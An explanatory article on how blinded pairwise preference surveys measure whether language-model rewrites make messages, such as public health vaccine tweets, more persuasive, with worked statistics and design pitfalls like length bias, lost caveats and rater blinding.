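# How blinded preference surveys test whether AI-rewritten text is more persuasive

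## What the test is, shown on a survey of vaccine messages

A blinded preference survey tests whether a language model, the kind of AI system that runs ChatGPT, makes a piece of writing more persuasive. The researcher has the model rewrite an existing message, such as a health department's tweet about vaccines. People then read both versions side by side, without knowing which one the model wrote, and choose the more persuasive one. If they choose the model's version clearly more than half the time, that is evidence that readers find it more persuasive.

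The method is cheap because it needs only two texts, one question and some respondents, usually from an online panel of people paid to answer surveys. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments on AI persuasion, including several in which crowd workers read pairs of texts and marked the more persuasive one. The texts in such studies range from political arguments to donation appeals.

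### How a comparison works

The original is the message as first written, and the rewrite is a language model's version of it. *Working With AI to Persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead compared vaccine messages that GPT-3, an early language model, composed from scratch with messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Messages written separately can differ in their facts, arguments and requests to the reader. A rewrite usually keeps most of the original's content, so comparing the two comes closer to measuring the effect of the editing.

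In a pairwise preference test, respondents see an original text and its rewrite side by side and say which is better on a stated quality, such as persuasiveness. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, used this method to test whether language models make claims sound more certain when they rephrase them. They recruited 138 people on the panel Prolific and showed them original sentences and model versions, labelled Text A and Text B in random order. Respondents said which text expressed more certainty, on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The same procedure can test a vaccine message if respondents are asked about persuasiveness instead of certainty.

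Blinding means not telling respondents which text a model produced, or that a model was involved at all. Giving the texts neutral names such as A and B is part of this. Respondents who know that a model produced one of the two texts may try to spot it, then vote for or against it because a machine wrote it.

Researchers usually summarize the answers with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which respondents choose the rewrite. A win rate of 50% means no overall preference. Suppose 100 people each compare six pairs and choose the rewrite in 330 of the 600 comparisons, a win rate of 55%. If all 600 choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, so the true rate would plausibly lie between 51% and 59%. But one person's six choices are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is often larger.

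The 50% benchmark applies only when readers choose between two options. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants chose among three abstracts of a research paper: one written by a person, one edited by a language model and one generated by a model. They preferred the edited abstract 45% of the time and each of the others 27 to 28% of the time. With two options, 45% would mean readers chose the other abstract more often, but with three, it is above the roughly one-third expected if readers had no preference.

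Researchers can show texts in pairs instead of asking for a score out of ten because comparing two texts is easier than placing one on an absolute scale. In the crowdsourcing experiment in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2023), workers saw two arguments side by side in random order and selected the more convincing one. One person's 7 may be another's 5, but both can say which of two messages they find more believable. A choice alone doesn't show how much better the preferred text is, so a slightly better rewrite and a far better one each earn one vote. Some researchers therefore add a question about strength. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), workers on Prolific compared short texts from news, chats, social media and political talks, chose the one with the more persuasive language and then judged how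 much more persuasive it was.

Human choices of this kind are now also used to build automated tests. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, had fifteen language models rewrite 230 human texts to make them more persuasive. A scoring program, rather than a person, compared each rewrite with its original in both orders. Its developers had trained it on people's pairwise judgements. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine automated persuasion tests, including this one, on the same fifteen models, and seven different models came first in at least one test. A model's rank on a rewriting test is therefore poor evidence of its rank at, say, persuading someone in conversation.

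### Perceived and actual persuasiveness

A pairwise preference test measures perceived persuasiveness, which is how persuasive people say a message is. It differs from actual persuasiveness, which is how much a message changes attitudes, intentions or behaviour compared with another message or with none.

The survey question sounds like one about persuasion, so it is easy to miss the difference between judging a message persuasive and being persuaded by it. Suppose two respondents compare a pair of vaccine messages. One had every recommended shot years ago, and the other has decided never to have one. Both can sincerely choose message B without changing their views. Their answers don't record what they thought about vaccines before or after reading, so no analysis of those answers can detect a change of mind. Noels and colleagues therefore class such judgements as proxies, and the review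 *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) cites earlier research in which perceived and actual effectiveness were only weakly related.

Researchers can also use other designs. One is to have readers rate each text on its own. In *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages*, participants read messages about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV) in random order and rated how persuasive they found them. These ratings still measure perceived persuasiveness. A second design measures attitudes before and after reading. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions from 0 to 100, read a paragraph on each and rated their agreement again. A third assigns people at random to different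 messages and compares the groups. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) describes a trial of this kind, which compared chatbots with standard written health materials among vaccine-hesitant parents. A fourth records behaviour. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much real money people gave to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser.

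Measuring actual persuasiveness takes more work. The trial with parents enrolled 1,297 people and asked about their intentions and their children's vaccinations again after 15 and 45 days, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026). Measuring behaviour can take the cooperation of a whole institution. *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations* reports a study in which researchers sent UCLA Health patients one of three text messages about a COVID-19 booster and measured how many got it. A preference survey needs no follow-up or institutional partner, so it can be a sensible first filter for someone with a dozen draft messages and a small budget, provided nobody reads the result as a measure of changed minds.

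### The vaccine-message survey

Two researchers released a survey of vaccine messages as a preprint in April 2025, and it is small enough to show every step of the procedure. They turned to ChatGPT because it is available to anyone, while smaller public health departments may lack the expertise or money to write effective messages about vaccination. They first had ChatGPT write messages from scratch, but found the results formulaic, with repeated claims that vaccination is crucial and appeals to the good of the community. So they used it to augment existing messages instead.

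The researchers collected six tweets of varying length from sources including the CDC, the World Health Organization, Britain's National Health Service, a local public health department and a private Twitter user. They presumed that people had written all six. They used a seventh message, the transcript of a video advertisement for a pneumococcal vaccine, to pilot the survey and left it out of the analysis.

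The researchers tried several prompts, the written instructions a user gives a model, and kept "Make this message more interesting" because it changed the originals most. This prompt often produced texts much longer than the originals, so they added a word limit of the original's word count plus five. For a 30-word tweet, they told ChatGPT to make it more interesting in 35 words. Longer messages still tended to score better. The researchers also used a prompt about making messages interesting, although the survey would measure how convincing they were.

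The researchers then posted the survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, and collected 200 responses. Each worker earned 10 cents for the survey, or less than 2 cents for each of the six comparisons. The workers in *The Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, hired on the same marketplace, earned 40 cents per judgement.

The survey's title and description presented it as a study of vaccination messaging and did not mention ChatGPT. Respondents first gave their age, race, gender and education. They then saw pairs of messages, each containing an original and its rewrite, labeled A and B. They chose the more convincing message in each pair and rated how much more convincing it was from 1 to 5. Another question required a specific answer. The researchers call it a comprehension test, but this type of question works as an attention check.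 It catches people who are not reading, while someone who reads the instruction but misunderstands the messages will pass. Respondents learned only at the end that ChatGPT had augmented half of the messages. They then rated how this knowledge would affect their opinion of a message, on a scale from -3 to 3, and could add a comment.

The survey was right to mention ChatGPT only after respondents had made every choice between A and B. Their attitudes towards AI could therefore affect the comparisons only if they guessed that AI was involved.

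Before analysing the answers, the researchers removed repeat responses from the same internet address and responses from everyone who failed the check question. They removed more using the survey software's scores for duplicates and bots. The paper gives two counts of the remaining responses, 136 and 138. On either count, the exclusions removed nearly a third of the sample. The difference between the counts is too small to matter for the arithmetic, but it leaves unclear exactly whose answers the results are based on. No later version of the paper that might explain the difference appears in *Feng Fu 0002*, the computer-science bibliography dblp's list for one of the two researchers, as of 9 February 2026. The list's only 2025 article on vaccination is a separate study of how people imitate each other's vaccination decisions.

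The vaccine maker Merck paid for part of the research with a grant from its programme for outside investigators. The programme supports studies that those investigators initiate, design and carry out themselves, according to Penn State Health News' *Merck Investigator Studies Program offers funding opportunities*. One of its streams is for research on confidence in vaccines, for which Merck invited proposals in its *2024 Area of Interest for Vaccination Confidence* (2024), but the survey's researchers do not say which stream their grant belonged to. Merck has an obvious interest in messages that lead more people to get vaccinated, but no obvious interest in whether ChatGPT or a health department writes the better tweet, which is what the survey compared.

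### The headline result

The researchers combined the choice and the strength rating into one score. They counted a choice of the rewrite as 1 and a choice of the original as -1, then multiplied by the strength rating. For example, choosing the rewrite as more convincing at strength 4 gives a score of 4, and choosing the original at strength 2 gives -2. Scores run from -5 to 5, and an average of 0 means that preferences for the two versions cancel out.

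This average can favor one version while the win rate favors the other. If six out of ten people slightly preferred the original (strength 1) and the other four strongly preferred the rewrite (strength 5), the rewrite would have a win rate of 40% but a positive average score of 1.4.

Four of the six rewrites did better than their originals, and the average score over all six was 0.107. In the abstract, the researchers write that the augmented messages were "rated slightly higher" than the originals, which is true of the answers they collected. Judging whether it would also hold for other people answering the same questions requires a statistical test, and the one they report gives t = 0.734 and p = 0.46.

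The t value is the average divided by its standard error, which is roughly how far an average from a sample of this size typically is from the true average. Here the average is less than one standard error from 0. The p value is the probability that a survey like this would produce an average at least this far from 0, in either direction, if people had no preference between originals and rewrites. Here it is about 46%. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p value is below 5%.

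A reader can also work backwards from these figures to the range of true averages that fit the data. Dividing the average by t recovers the standard error:

0.107 / 0.734 ≈ 0.146

For a sample of this size, a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.98 standard errors to each side of the average:

0.107 ± 1.98 × 0.146 ≈ -0.18 to 0.40

So the survey results are consistent with a small preference for the rewrites, no preference, or a small preference for the originals. The phrase "slightly higher" gives the middle of that range but not its width.

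Scores on the scale from -5 to 5 are easier to interpret when roughly converted into win rates. If every respondent had given the same strength rating, s, and a share w of the choices had gone to the rewrite, the average score would be s × (2w - 1). With a strength of 3, an average of 0.107 corresponds to a win rate of just under 52%, and the interval runs from 47% to about 57%. Real respondents varied in their ratings, so these percentages only illustrate roughly how close the result was to an even split.

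Four of the six rewrites scored higher than the originals, but this adds little evidence that they were more persuasive, because six tosses of a fair coin come up heads four or more times in 34% of cases. A message's score was also related to whether it appeared first or second in its pair, which makes the narrow wins even harder to attribute to ChatGPT.

The interval is evidence against a large effect among respondents like these. If they had typically favoured the rewrites by even one point on the scale, the average would have been far above 0.40. The rewrites may still have a small advantage that the survey was too small to detect. With a standard error of 0.146, the true average would have to be about 0.41 for a survey of this size to have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. Having the same chance of detecting a true average of 0.107 would have required around 2,000 valid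 responses.

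## How the rewrite is made, and what changes besides persuasiveness

More respondents would have narrowed the interval around the vaccine survey's average, but only for the six rewrites they saw. ChatGPT's output is partly random, so the same prompt could have produced six different rewrites on another run, and another prompt or model might have produced rewrites that differed far more. A preference survey tests one model, one prompt and one way of choosing among outputs. Its result is weak evidence about AI editing in general unless those choices are typical of how people use the tool.

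### What the prompt asks for

*Working with Large Language Models to Enhance Messaging Effectiveness for Vaccine Confidence* (Gullison and Fu, 2025) reports the vaccine survey. Gullison and Fu asked ChatGPT for interesting messages but asked respondents to pick convincing ones, so a rewrite could follow the prompt and still lose. A joke or a surprising opening makes a vaccine message more interesting, while a reason to trust the vaccine may make it more convincing but rather dull. A request for clearer text calls for shorter sentences and plainer words, while a request for a paraphrase calls only for different wording.

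Models also follow some of these requests better than others. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (*Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, 2026) had three mid-sized models write arguments at five requested levels of a quality such as persuasiveness or clarity, from none to the maximum. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, then ranked the arguments by that quality. For persuasiveness, the ranking closely followed the requested levels, with average correlations of 0.81, 0.98 and 0.96 for the three models, where 1 is a perfect match. For clarity, the correlations were -0.02, 0.52 and 0.65, so asking for more clarity often did not produce text that GPT-4.1 ranked as clearer.

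Combining requests made control worse. When the prompt also set a level of humour, the correlations for persuasiveness fell to 0.58, 0.83 and 0.84. A model did the judging, and the models tested are small by current standards, so a frontier model may well do better. But a prompt for a "clear, friendly and persuasive" message contains three requests, and if the rewrite wins, the result won't show which of them helped.

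Changing one word in a request can change the tone of the text a model writes. In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, pairs of requests that differed only in the recipient's gender, such as a message to "my female coworker" or "my male coworker". The models wrote more affectionate and polite messages to women and more direct ones to men. Some of the models refused many requests for political arguments. A researcher using one of those models would have to decide how to handle any originals it refused to rewrite.

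### Persuasive-Pairs

The Persuasive-Pairs data set shows how much the instruction matters when people are the judges. Amalie Pauli, Isabelle Augenstein and Ira Assent built it for *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*. In April 2024 they had three models rewrite texts of 75 to 300 characters, including Twitter headlines and excerpts from US presidential debates. GPT-4 wrote half of the rewrites, LLaMA 3 a third and the smaller Mixtral the rest.

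The researchers asked for a more persuasive version of half the texts and a less persuasive version of the other half, at about the original length. In a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to every request, they also told each model to act as a rhetorician and listed devices such as emotional appeals, loaded language and exaggeration. The rewrites therefore show what the models did with a good deal of guidance.

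Three people judged each of the 2,697 pairs. Each person chose one text and rated its lead as marginal, moderate or heavy, so there were six possible answers and no neutral option. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Raters worked in batches of 90 pairs. Each batch also included two attention checks and five pairs on which people in a pilot had largely agreed. The researchers accepted a batch only if the rater made at most one mistake on these seven questions and agreed sufficiently with the other raters of the same batch. They discarded the rest, 15.9% of the annotations, and had other people redo them. This removed careless work, but it could also remove a careful rater with unusual taste, so the figure of 0.61 partly reflects the rule. Only 18 people, all with degrees in the arts or humanities, supplied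 the final ratings.

Raters' judgments matched the instruction more often when a model was told to make a text less persuasive than when it was told to make it more persuasive. One likely reason is that the researchers had picked texts that already showed signs of persuasion, such as propaganda techniques or clickbait, which left less room to make them more persuasive.

Five models also paraphrased about 200 new texts with no mention of persuasion, and a scoring program trained on the human ratings compared each paraphrase with its original. On average, every model's paraphrases scored as less persuasive than the originals. Human raters confirmed this for LLaMA 3. They rated the originals more persuasive by an average of 1.13 on a scale from -3 to 3. The originals were unusually rhetorical, so almost any rewording might have weakened them, and paraphrasing a bland public notice might not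 make it less persuasive. The result also depended on the system prompt. When LLaMA 3 was given the role of a tabloid journalist, its typical "neutral" paraphrase scored as more persuasive than the original.

Those models are now several generations old, and more recent evidence suggests that light editing makes language stronger. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. In general revisions, the models used 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones, while the students' own revisions typically changed each emotional category by less than 5%. Even when the prompt asked for minimal edits, the models used at least 40% more adjectives. Emotional words are only one part of persuasive language, and nobody rated these essays for persuasiveness,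 but researchers can't assume that a current model preserves the tone when it paraphrases or lightly edits a text.

### Choosing among prompts and outputs

Gullison and Fu chose their prompt for how much it changed the messages. This is a milder form of selection than keeping the prompt whose messages seemed most persuasive. It still shaped the result, because a prompt that changes a message a lot is more likely to alter its facts. Gullison and Fu suggest that future studies let respondents rank the prompts instead of relying on the researchers' judgement.

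Using respondents' choices in a pilot to select the rewriting prompt can also bias the results. Suppose a researcher pilots five prompts, each with 40 people who make one choice each, and readers have no preference between any of the rewrites and the originals. Each pilot win rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the highest of the five will average about 59% by chance. A researcher who reports that figure, or adds the pilot answers to the main results, is counting luck as evidence that readers prefer the rewrites. With new respondents, the winning prompt's expected win rate is 50%.

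New respondents don't solve the whole problem. If the researcher generates ten rewrites of each message and picks the best by eye, the survey may accurately measure how well those picks do, but the result depends on the researcher's judgment as well as the model. A health department that posts the first draft should expect weaker results. Hand-picking is reasonable if users will do it too, but the report has to describe it, including how many drafts the person chose from.

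The remedy is for the researcher to choose and write down the procedure before seeing any results. This includes the model and its exact version, the full prompt, the settings, the number of outputs and the rule for accepting one, such as taking the first complete output that has the right length and keeps all the facts. Gullison and Fu name only ChatGPT, which doesn't identify the version because companies update models under the same product name.

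Sampling several rewrites of each original and showing each respondent one of them at random also helps. If one rewrite of a tweet wins 65% of its comparisons and another from the same prompt wins 45%, a survey with a single rewrite could have reported either result. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of legal writing, generated 50 outputs for each task at each of three quality levels, so its results didn't depend on a few unusually good drafts. With so many outputs, however, two lawyers rarely judged the same pair, which made it hard to measure how much they agreed.

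### Why longer text wins

Readers often prefer the longer of two texts. It has room for more reasons and details, and it can look more carefully written. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare AI answers, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. In comparisons of medical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were systematically longer, though longer answers were not always better on measures that matter for safety.

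Yang and colleagues tested the effect of length directly. They had prompted a model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, and the better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. In a follow-up, they kept the excellent documents but generated new versions of the weaker ones, making them longer than the excellent ones. Twelve lawyers who had already judged the original pairs then judged 300 of the same pairs with the new versions. The excellent documents' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

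The researchers used a simple model to separate the two influences. Let Q be the advantage that comes from everything except length, and L the advantage that comes from being longer. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of L and, by assumption, leaves Q alone:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L ≈ 0.133 and Q ≈ 0.070. At equal length, the excellent documents would have won about 57% of the time, so roughly two thirds of their original advantage was associated with length. The two-thirds share is uncertain because the 95% interval for Q runs from 0.7 to 13.2 percentage points. Some of L may also be deserved, since the extra pages can contain useful analysis.

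Length also correlated with the ratings in Persuasive-Pairs, whose texts are much shorter than legal documents. The difference in length between the two texts in a pair had a rank correlation of 0.388 with the human scores, compared with 0.845 for the trained scoring program, which processed the texts themselves. The correlation with length doesn't prove that raters rewarded length itself. The models tended to write more when asked to be more persuasive and less when asked to be less persuasive, so length partly reflected the instruction. When the researchers removed the length instruction for GPT-4, the program scored its "more persuasive" rewrites even higher.

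### What a word limit can do

A word limit keeps a rewrite from winning just because it is much longer than the original. The vaccine survey allowed rewrites five extra words, which only partly controlled for length. Five words add 10% to a 50-word message but 50% to a 10-word one, and the allowance always favours the rewrite.

Models also miss length limits. They produce text one small piece at a time and have no built-in word counter. *LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2025) asked 26 models to add a word count to the end of their texts, and the counts were often wrong. One model repeated the requested word count even when its text had a different length.

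Current models still struggle with exact word limits. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The models complied 49.5% of the time, and the average error over all answers was 0.71 words. Compliance fell to 28.9% when the prompt phrased the same limit as an instruction to avoid every other word count. A range was much easier to follow. When asked directly for 8 to 12 words, six of the models complied on 89.4% of attempts.

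Counting a finished text is a different task, and newer models do it well. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Fable 5 correctly counted lists of up to about 317 items, with a few slips. A model that drafts, counts and revises before it answers can therefore correct some of its misses. Zhang and colleagues saw an older Claude model do this with short texts. Zhan and colleagues had switched off this kind of reasoning for GPT-5.5.

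Survey designers can handle length in practice by asking the model for a narrow word range and counting the words with ordinary software. Models follow "at most 30 words" far more reliably than "exactly 30 words", but it is a poor substitute for a range because a 15-word rewrite also satisfies it and may lose for being short. For their longer documents, Yang and colleagues accepted the first complete output that was within 5% of the target length and longer than the competing text. If an output failed, they adjusted the requested number and tried again. A mechanical rule like this also works for tweets and prevents researchers from choosing the rewrites they like best.

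### Matching length or adjusting for it

Matching means showing only pairs of about equal length. Adjusting means letting the lengths vary and estimating the effect of length afterwards. A common way to adjust is to fit an equation such as

ln(w / (1 - w)) = a + b × d

where w is the win rate of a rewrite and d is the number of words it has beyond the original. The value of b shows how much each extra word helps, and a shows the preference that would remain if the two texts were equally long.

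The equation works only if d varies across messages. If every rewrite is five words longer than its original, the data can't separate a general preference for the rewrites (a) from the effect of five extra words (5b). The survey also needs a good number of messages, because each message has only one length difference and adding respondents doesn't add new ones.

Adjustment can also remove too much. Suppose a model adds a sentence explaining that the vaccine is free, and readers prefer the rewrite because of it. The equation will attribute some of that preference to length, even though it came from useful information. Matching lengths avoids this calculation, but it tests only whether the model can make better use of the same space. That is usually what a health department wants to know about tweets and text messages, where space is limited anyway. For a letter or web page, it makes more sense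 to also test the rewrite at its natural length and report both results.

### The vaccine survey's length result

In their abstract, Gullison and Fu write that ChatGPT's messages "generally scored higher when they were longer". They base this on a line fitted through six points, one for each rewrite, with a p value of 0.77. If length and score were unrelated, six messages would still produce a line at least this steep about three times in four.

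The researchers report a correlation coefficient of 0.00807, but this must be the slope of the line, meaning that a message ten words longer scored about 0.08 points higher on the scale from -5 to 5. With six points, a p value of 0.77 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant. When the researchers looked at only the four rewrites that appeared first in their pairs, the line was a little steeper, but the p value was still 0.53.

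Even a stronger correlation wouldn't have shown that respondents favour longer text, because the analysis used the length of each rewrite, not the difference in length between the rewrite and its original. Each rewrite could add at most five words, so long rewrites mostly came from long originals, and respondents never chose between a long message and a short one. At best, a correlation could show that ChatGPT edits long messages better than short ones. The researchers suggest this and recommend ChatGPT particularly for longer messages, but the results from six messages support neither that advice nor the opposite.

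### When the rewrite says something else

The rewrites in the vaccine survey were more urgent and had more exclamation marks than the originals, with added phrases such as "Don't wait!" and "Get vaccinated today!". Exclamation marks change the tone, but "Get vaccinated today!" also adds a request, which changes the content if the original only explained who can get the vaccine. If respondents prefer such a rewrite, they may be responding to the request and not to better wording, and a person could have added the request to the original in a few seconds.

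Lost caveats are a more serious problem. In Persuasive-Pairs, the words most typical of the less persuasive versions included "might", "possible" and "potentially", while "truly", "must" and "absolutely" were typical of the more persuasive ones. A rewrite that changes "may reduce your risk" to "protects you" fits this pattern, and it may be judged more persuasive because it claims more than the evidence supports. The rewrites were also harder to read, which is a drawback for a message meant for everyone. They averaged 51 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where 60 to 70 is plain English, compared with 68 for the originals.

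Careful instructions reduce such changes but don't eliminate them. In one condition, Abdulhai and colleagues told their models to correct only surface errors. One student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped the "perhaps". When asked for a general revision, GPT-5 mini replaced a student's list of objections to self-driving cars with a remark that the technology is imperfect.

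The researchers measured such shifts across all 86 essays by turning each text into a set of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the numbers before and after editing. The models' edits shifted the numbers more than the students' own revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. The numbers also reflect style, so a large shift doesn't prove that a claim changed. The models had received an expert's advice on improving each essay, which may have encouraged them to change more than the grammar. The examples are firmer evidence because readers can check them line by line.

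If the survey uses short messages, every pair can be checked this way. Before the survey starts, someone lists each fact, caveat and request in the original and marks whether the rewrite keeps, changes or omits it. They then list everything the rewrite adds and check any new fact against a reliable source. A second person should repeat the check independently, since it is easy to overlook a dropped "may".

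### One message from prompt to content check

One invented example is this 26-word message: "Free flu shots are available at the Mill Street clinic this Saturday from 9 to 1. A flu shot can lower your risk of severe illness."

Suppose a researcher asks a model to make the original message more persuasive in 31 words, the limit under the vaccine survey's rule, and the model returns: "Don't wait! Protect yourself and the people you love from the flu. Walk in to the Mill Street clinic this Saturday for your free shot, and stay healthy all winter long!" This has 31 words, so it passes the length check, but it is 19% longer than the original.

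The researcher then tries a stricter prompt, telling the model to use 24 to 28 words, keep every fact and caveat, and add no new facts or promises. The model returns: "Give yourself a better chance against severe flu: a free shot can lower your risk. Visit the Mill Street clinic this Saturday, from 9 to 1." This has 26 words, the same as the original.

| In the original | 31-word rewrite | 26-word rewrite |
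|---|---|---|
| The shots are free | Kept | Kept |
| Mill Street clinic, this Saturday | Kept | Kept |
| From 9 to 1 | Missing | Kept |
| Can lower the risk of severe illness | Changed to staying healthy all winter | Kept |
| Not in the original | Urgency, protection for loved ones, no appointment needed | A request to visit the clinic |

The 31-word version might well win a preference survey, but it promises something no flu shot can guarantee, may wrongly tell people that they don't need an appointment, and leaves out when the clinic closes. The 26-word version puts the benefit first and the practical details last, and a win for it would be some evidence about the effect of the editing. It adds only the request to visit, which is a judgement call because the original just implies it. The researcher should decide before the survey whether the rules allow it.

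The researcher should also record how many drafts fail the check. If four in ten fail and are excluded, the win rate applies only to the model's drafts after someone has screened them. A health department that skips the check will eventually post a draft that would have failed it.

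## What raters know or guess about who wrote the text

Researchers can hide from raters which text is the rewrite, that a model was involved at all, and what result the researchers hope for. But a rewrite that keeps every fact and matches the original's length can still sound like ChatGPT, which may be enough for raters to identify it.

### How each kind of blinding fails

Labeling the messages A and B doesn't hide a rewrite's style. By the third of the vaccine survey's six pairs, a respondent may notice that one message in each pair tends to have more exclamation marks, and their later choices may then reflect whether they like that style in general. Giving each person fewer pairs helps, as does adding a few pairs in which humans wrote both messages. If the pairs come in random order, researchers can also check for learning by comparing the rewrites' win rate in respondents' first pair with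 the rate in their last.

To conceal that a model was involved, a survey can't mention AI in its title, description, consent form or any question before the last choice. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, kept all mention of AI out of the instructions and screens that their blind group saw. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, also ran a comparison without labels, but they asked workers to first guess which text a person had written and then choose the better one. Those workers didn't know which text was which, but they all had AI in mind when they chose.

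Respondents to a preference survey know it is about persuasiveness because they are asked about it, but researchers can still hide the answer they expect. A survey title such as "Can AI improve vaccine messages?" reveals both the use of AI and the hoped-for result, and some respondents will try to give the researchers that result. Gullison and Fu avoided this by using a neutral title and description.

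Whether participants know a study's purpose matters more when researchers measure changes of mind. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, told participants only that they were in a public opinion survey. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without disclosure and by 13.1 when a label identified the chatbot as AI. When participants also read the chatbot's instructions to persuade them, support rose by only 6.3 points. This suggests that knowing a purpose can matter more than knowing a source, although the instructions revealed the chatbot's purpose and not the experiment's.

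### How well people recognise AI text

Most people are bad at telling whether AI wrote a text when they read one text at a time. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. AI-edited text could be even harder to recognise, since much of it is the writer's own.

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Gemma 3 refine six LinkedIn posts from before 2020. Each of the 214 participants rated one original and three altered posts, and only afterwards judged whether a person had written each one without AI. Participants were right 49.1% of the time, which the researchers call near chance.

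That figure understates how well participants could tell the posts apart, because three quarters of the posts were altered, participants could answer "don't know", and they tended to assume a human author. They suspected AI in 43% of the altered posts but in only 22% of the originals, so they noticed some difference, though too little to judge any single post reliably. Participants suspected AI in 41% of the posts that the models had refined to fit LinkedIn, and this did not fall when the prompt also asked for text that did not sound like AI (45%).

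People who often use AI for writing are far better at recognising AI text than people who don't. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The five who often used AI for writing identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones as AI, while the four who did not use it for writing identified 57% and mislabelled about half. The five frequent users' majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, which included some by newer models and some that models had reworked to avoid detection. They looked for words that AI uses often, such as "crucial", as well as formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings.

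The researchers had recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of the best early performer, so the group's results show what is possible rather than typical. The articles were also much longer than a tweet, and a model had written them from little more than a title. Still, an online panel in 2026 will include many people who work with AI text every day, so it is risky to assume that raters can't recognise it.

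AI text is probably easier to recognise when raters see it beside another text. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons, but preferred it in 60.4%. Both questions were on the same screen, so one judgment may have influenced the other, and the AI answers were not rewrites of the human ones. Still, the result suggests that labelling texts A and B may do very little to hide which one is AI-written, and that readers who recognise AI text don't necessarily reject it.

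### The research-abstract study

The 45% preference for edited abstracts in *LLM or Human?* is an average across readers who knew who had written each version and readers who didn't, and the two groups' preferences differed greatly.

The researchers recruited 69 people with a background in machine learning or statistics, 53 through an annotation company and 16 from their own employer. About four in five held or were working towards a doctorate. The study used 150 abstracts of machine-learning papers from October 2019 to October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, edited each abstract and separately wrote a new one based on the rest of the paper.

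For each of three papers, participants read one version, rated it on 18 statements about qualities such as clarity and trustworthiness, then saw all three versions and picked one. The researchers told about half of the participants how each version was produced. The others had to guess how the version they read first was produced.

The informed group picked the edited version 55% of the time, while the guessing group had no statistically significant preference. The published figures allow a rough calculation of the guessing group's rate. There were 205 choices in all, 107 of them by informed readers:

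(0.45 × 205 - 0.55 × 107) / 98 ≈ 0.34

This is almost exactly the one third expected from readers with no preference. The overall 45% averages one group that clearly favoured edited abstracts with another that didn't, so it is poor evidence that the editing itself made the abstracts better. But with 98 choices, the margin of error is at least 9 percentage points, so a modest preference could have gone unnoticed. A stronger model might also have produced better edits.

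The label may have helped because all the readers had used language models, and some wrote that a person's ideas with a model's polish made the best combination. The researchers also suggest that knowing the source freed readers to judge the content. Those who had to guess the source looked for clues such as odd phrasing or a robotic tone, but only 35 of their 98 guesses were right, against about 33 expected by chance. This group was not fully blind, since its members knew that a model might have written any abstract. A third group that heard nothing about AI would have made a cleaner comparison.

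### What labels do to preferences

In other studies, people liked text less when it was labelled as AI-written. Zhu and colleagues had three models from 2024 or earlier rephrase introductions from Wikipedia, summarise news articles and write persuasive paragraphs. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each result with a human text. Haverals and Martin had 556 people compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story in many styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. Both teams showed some people no labels, some the true labels, and some swapped labels, with the AI text marked as human and the human text as AI.

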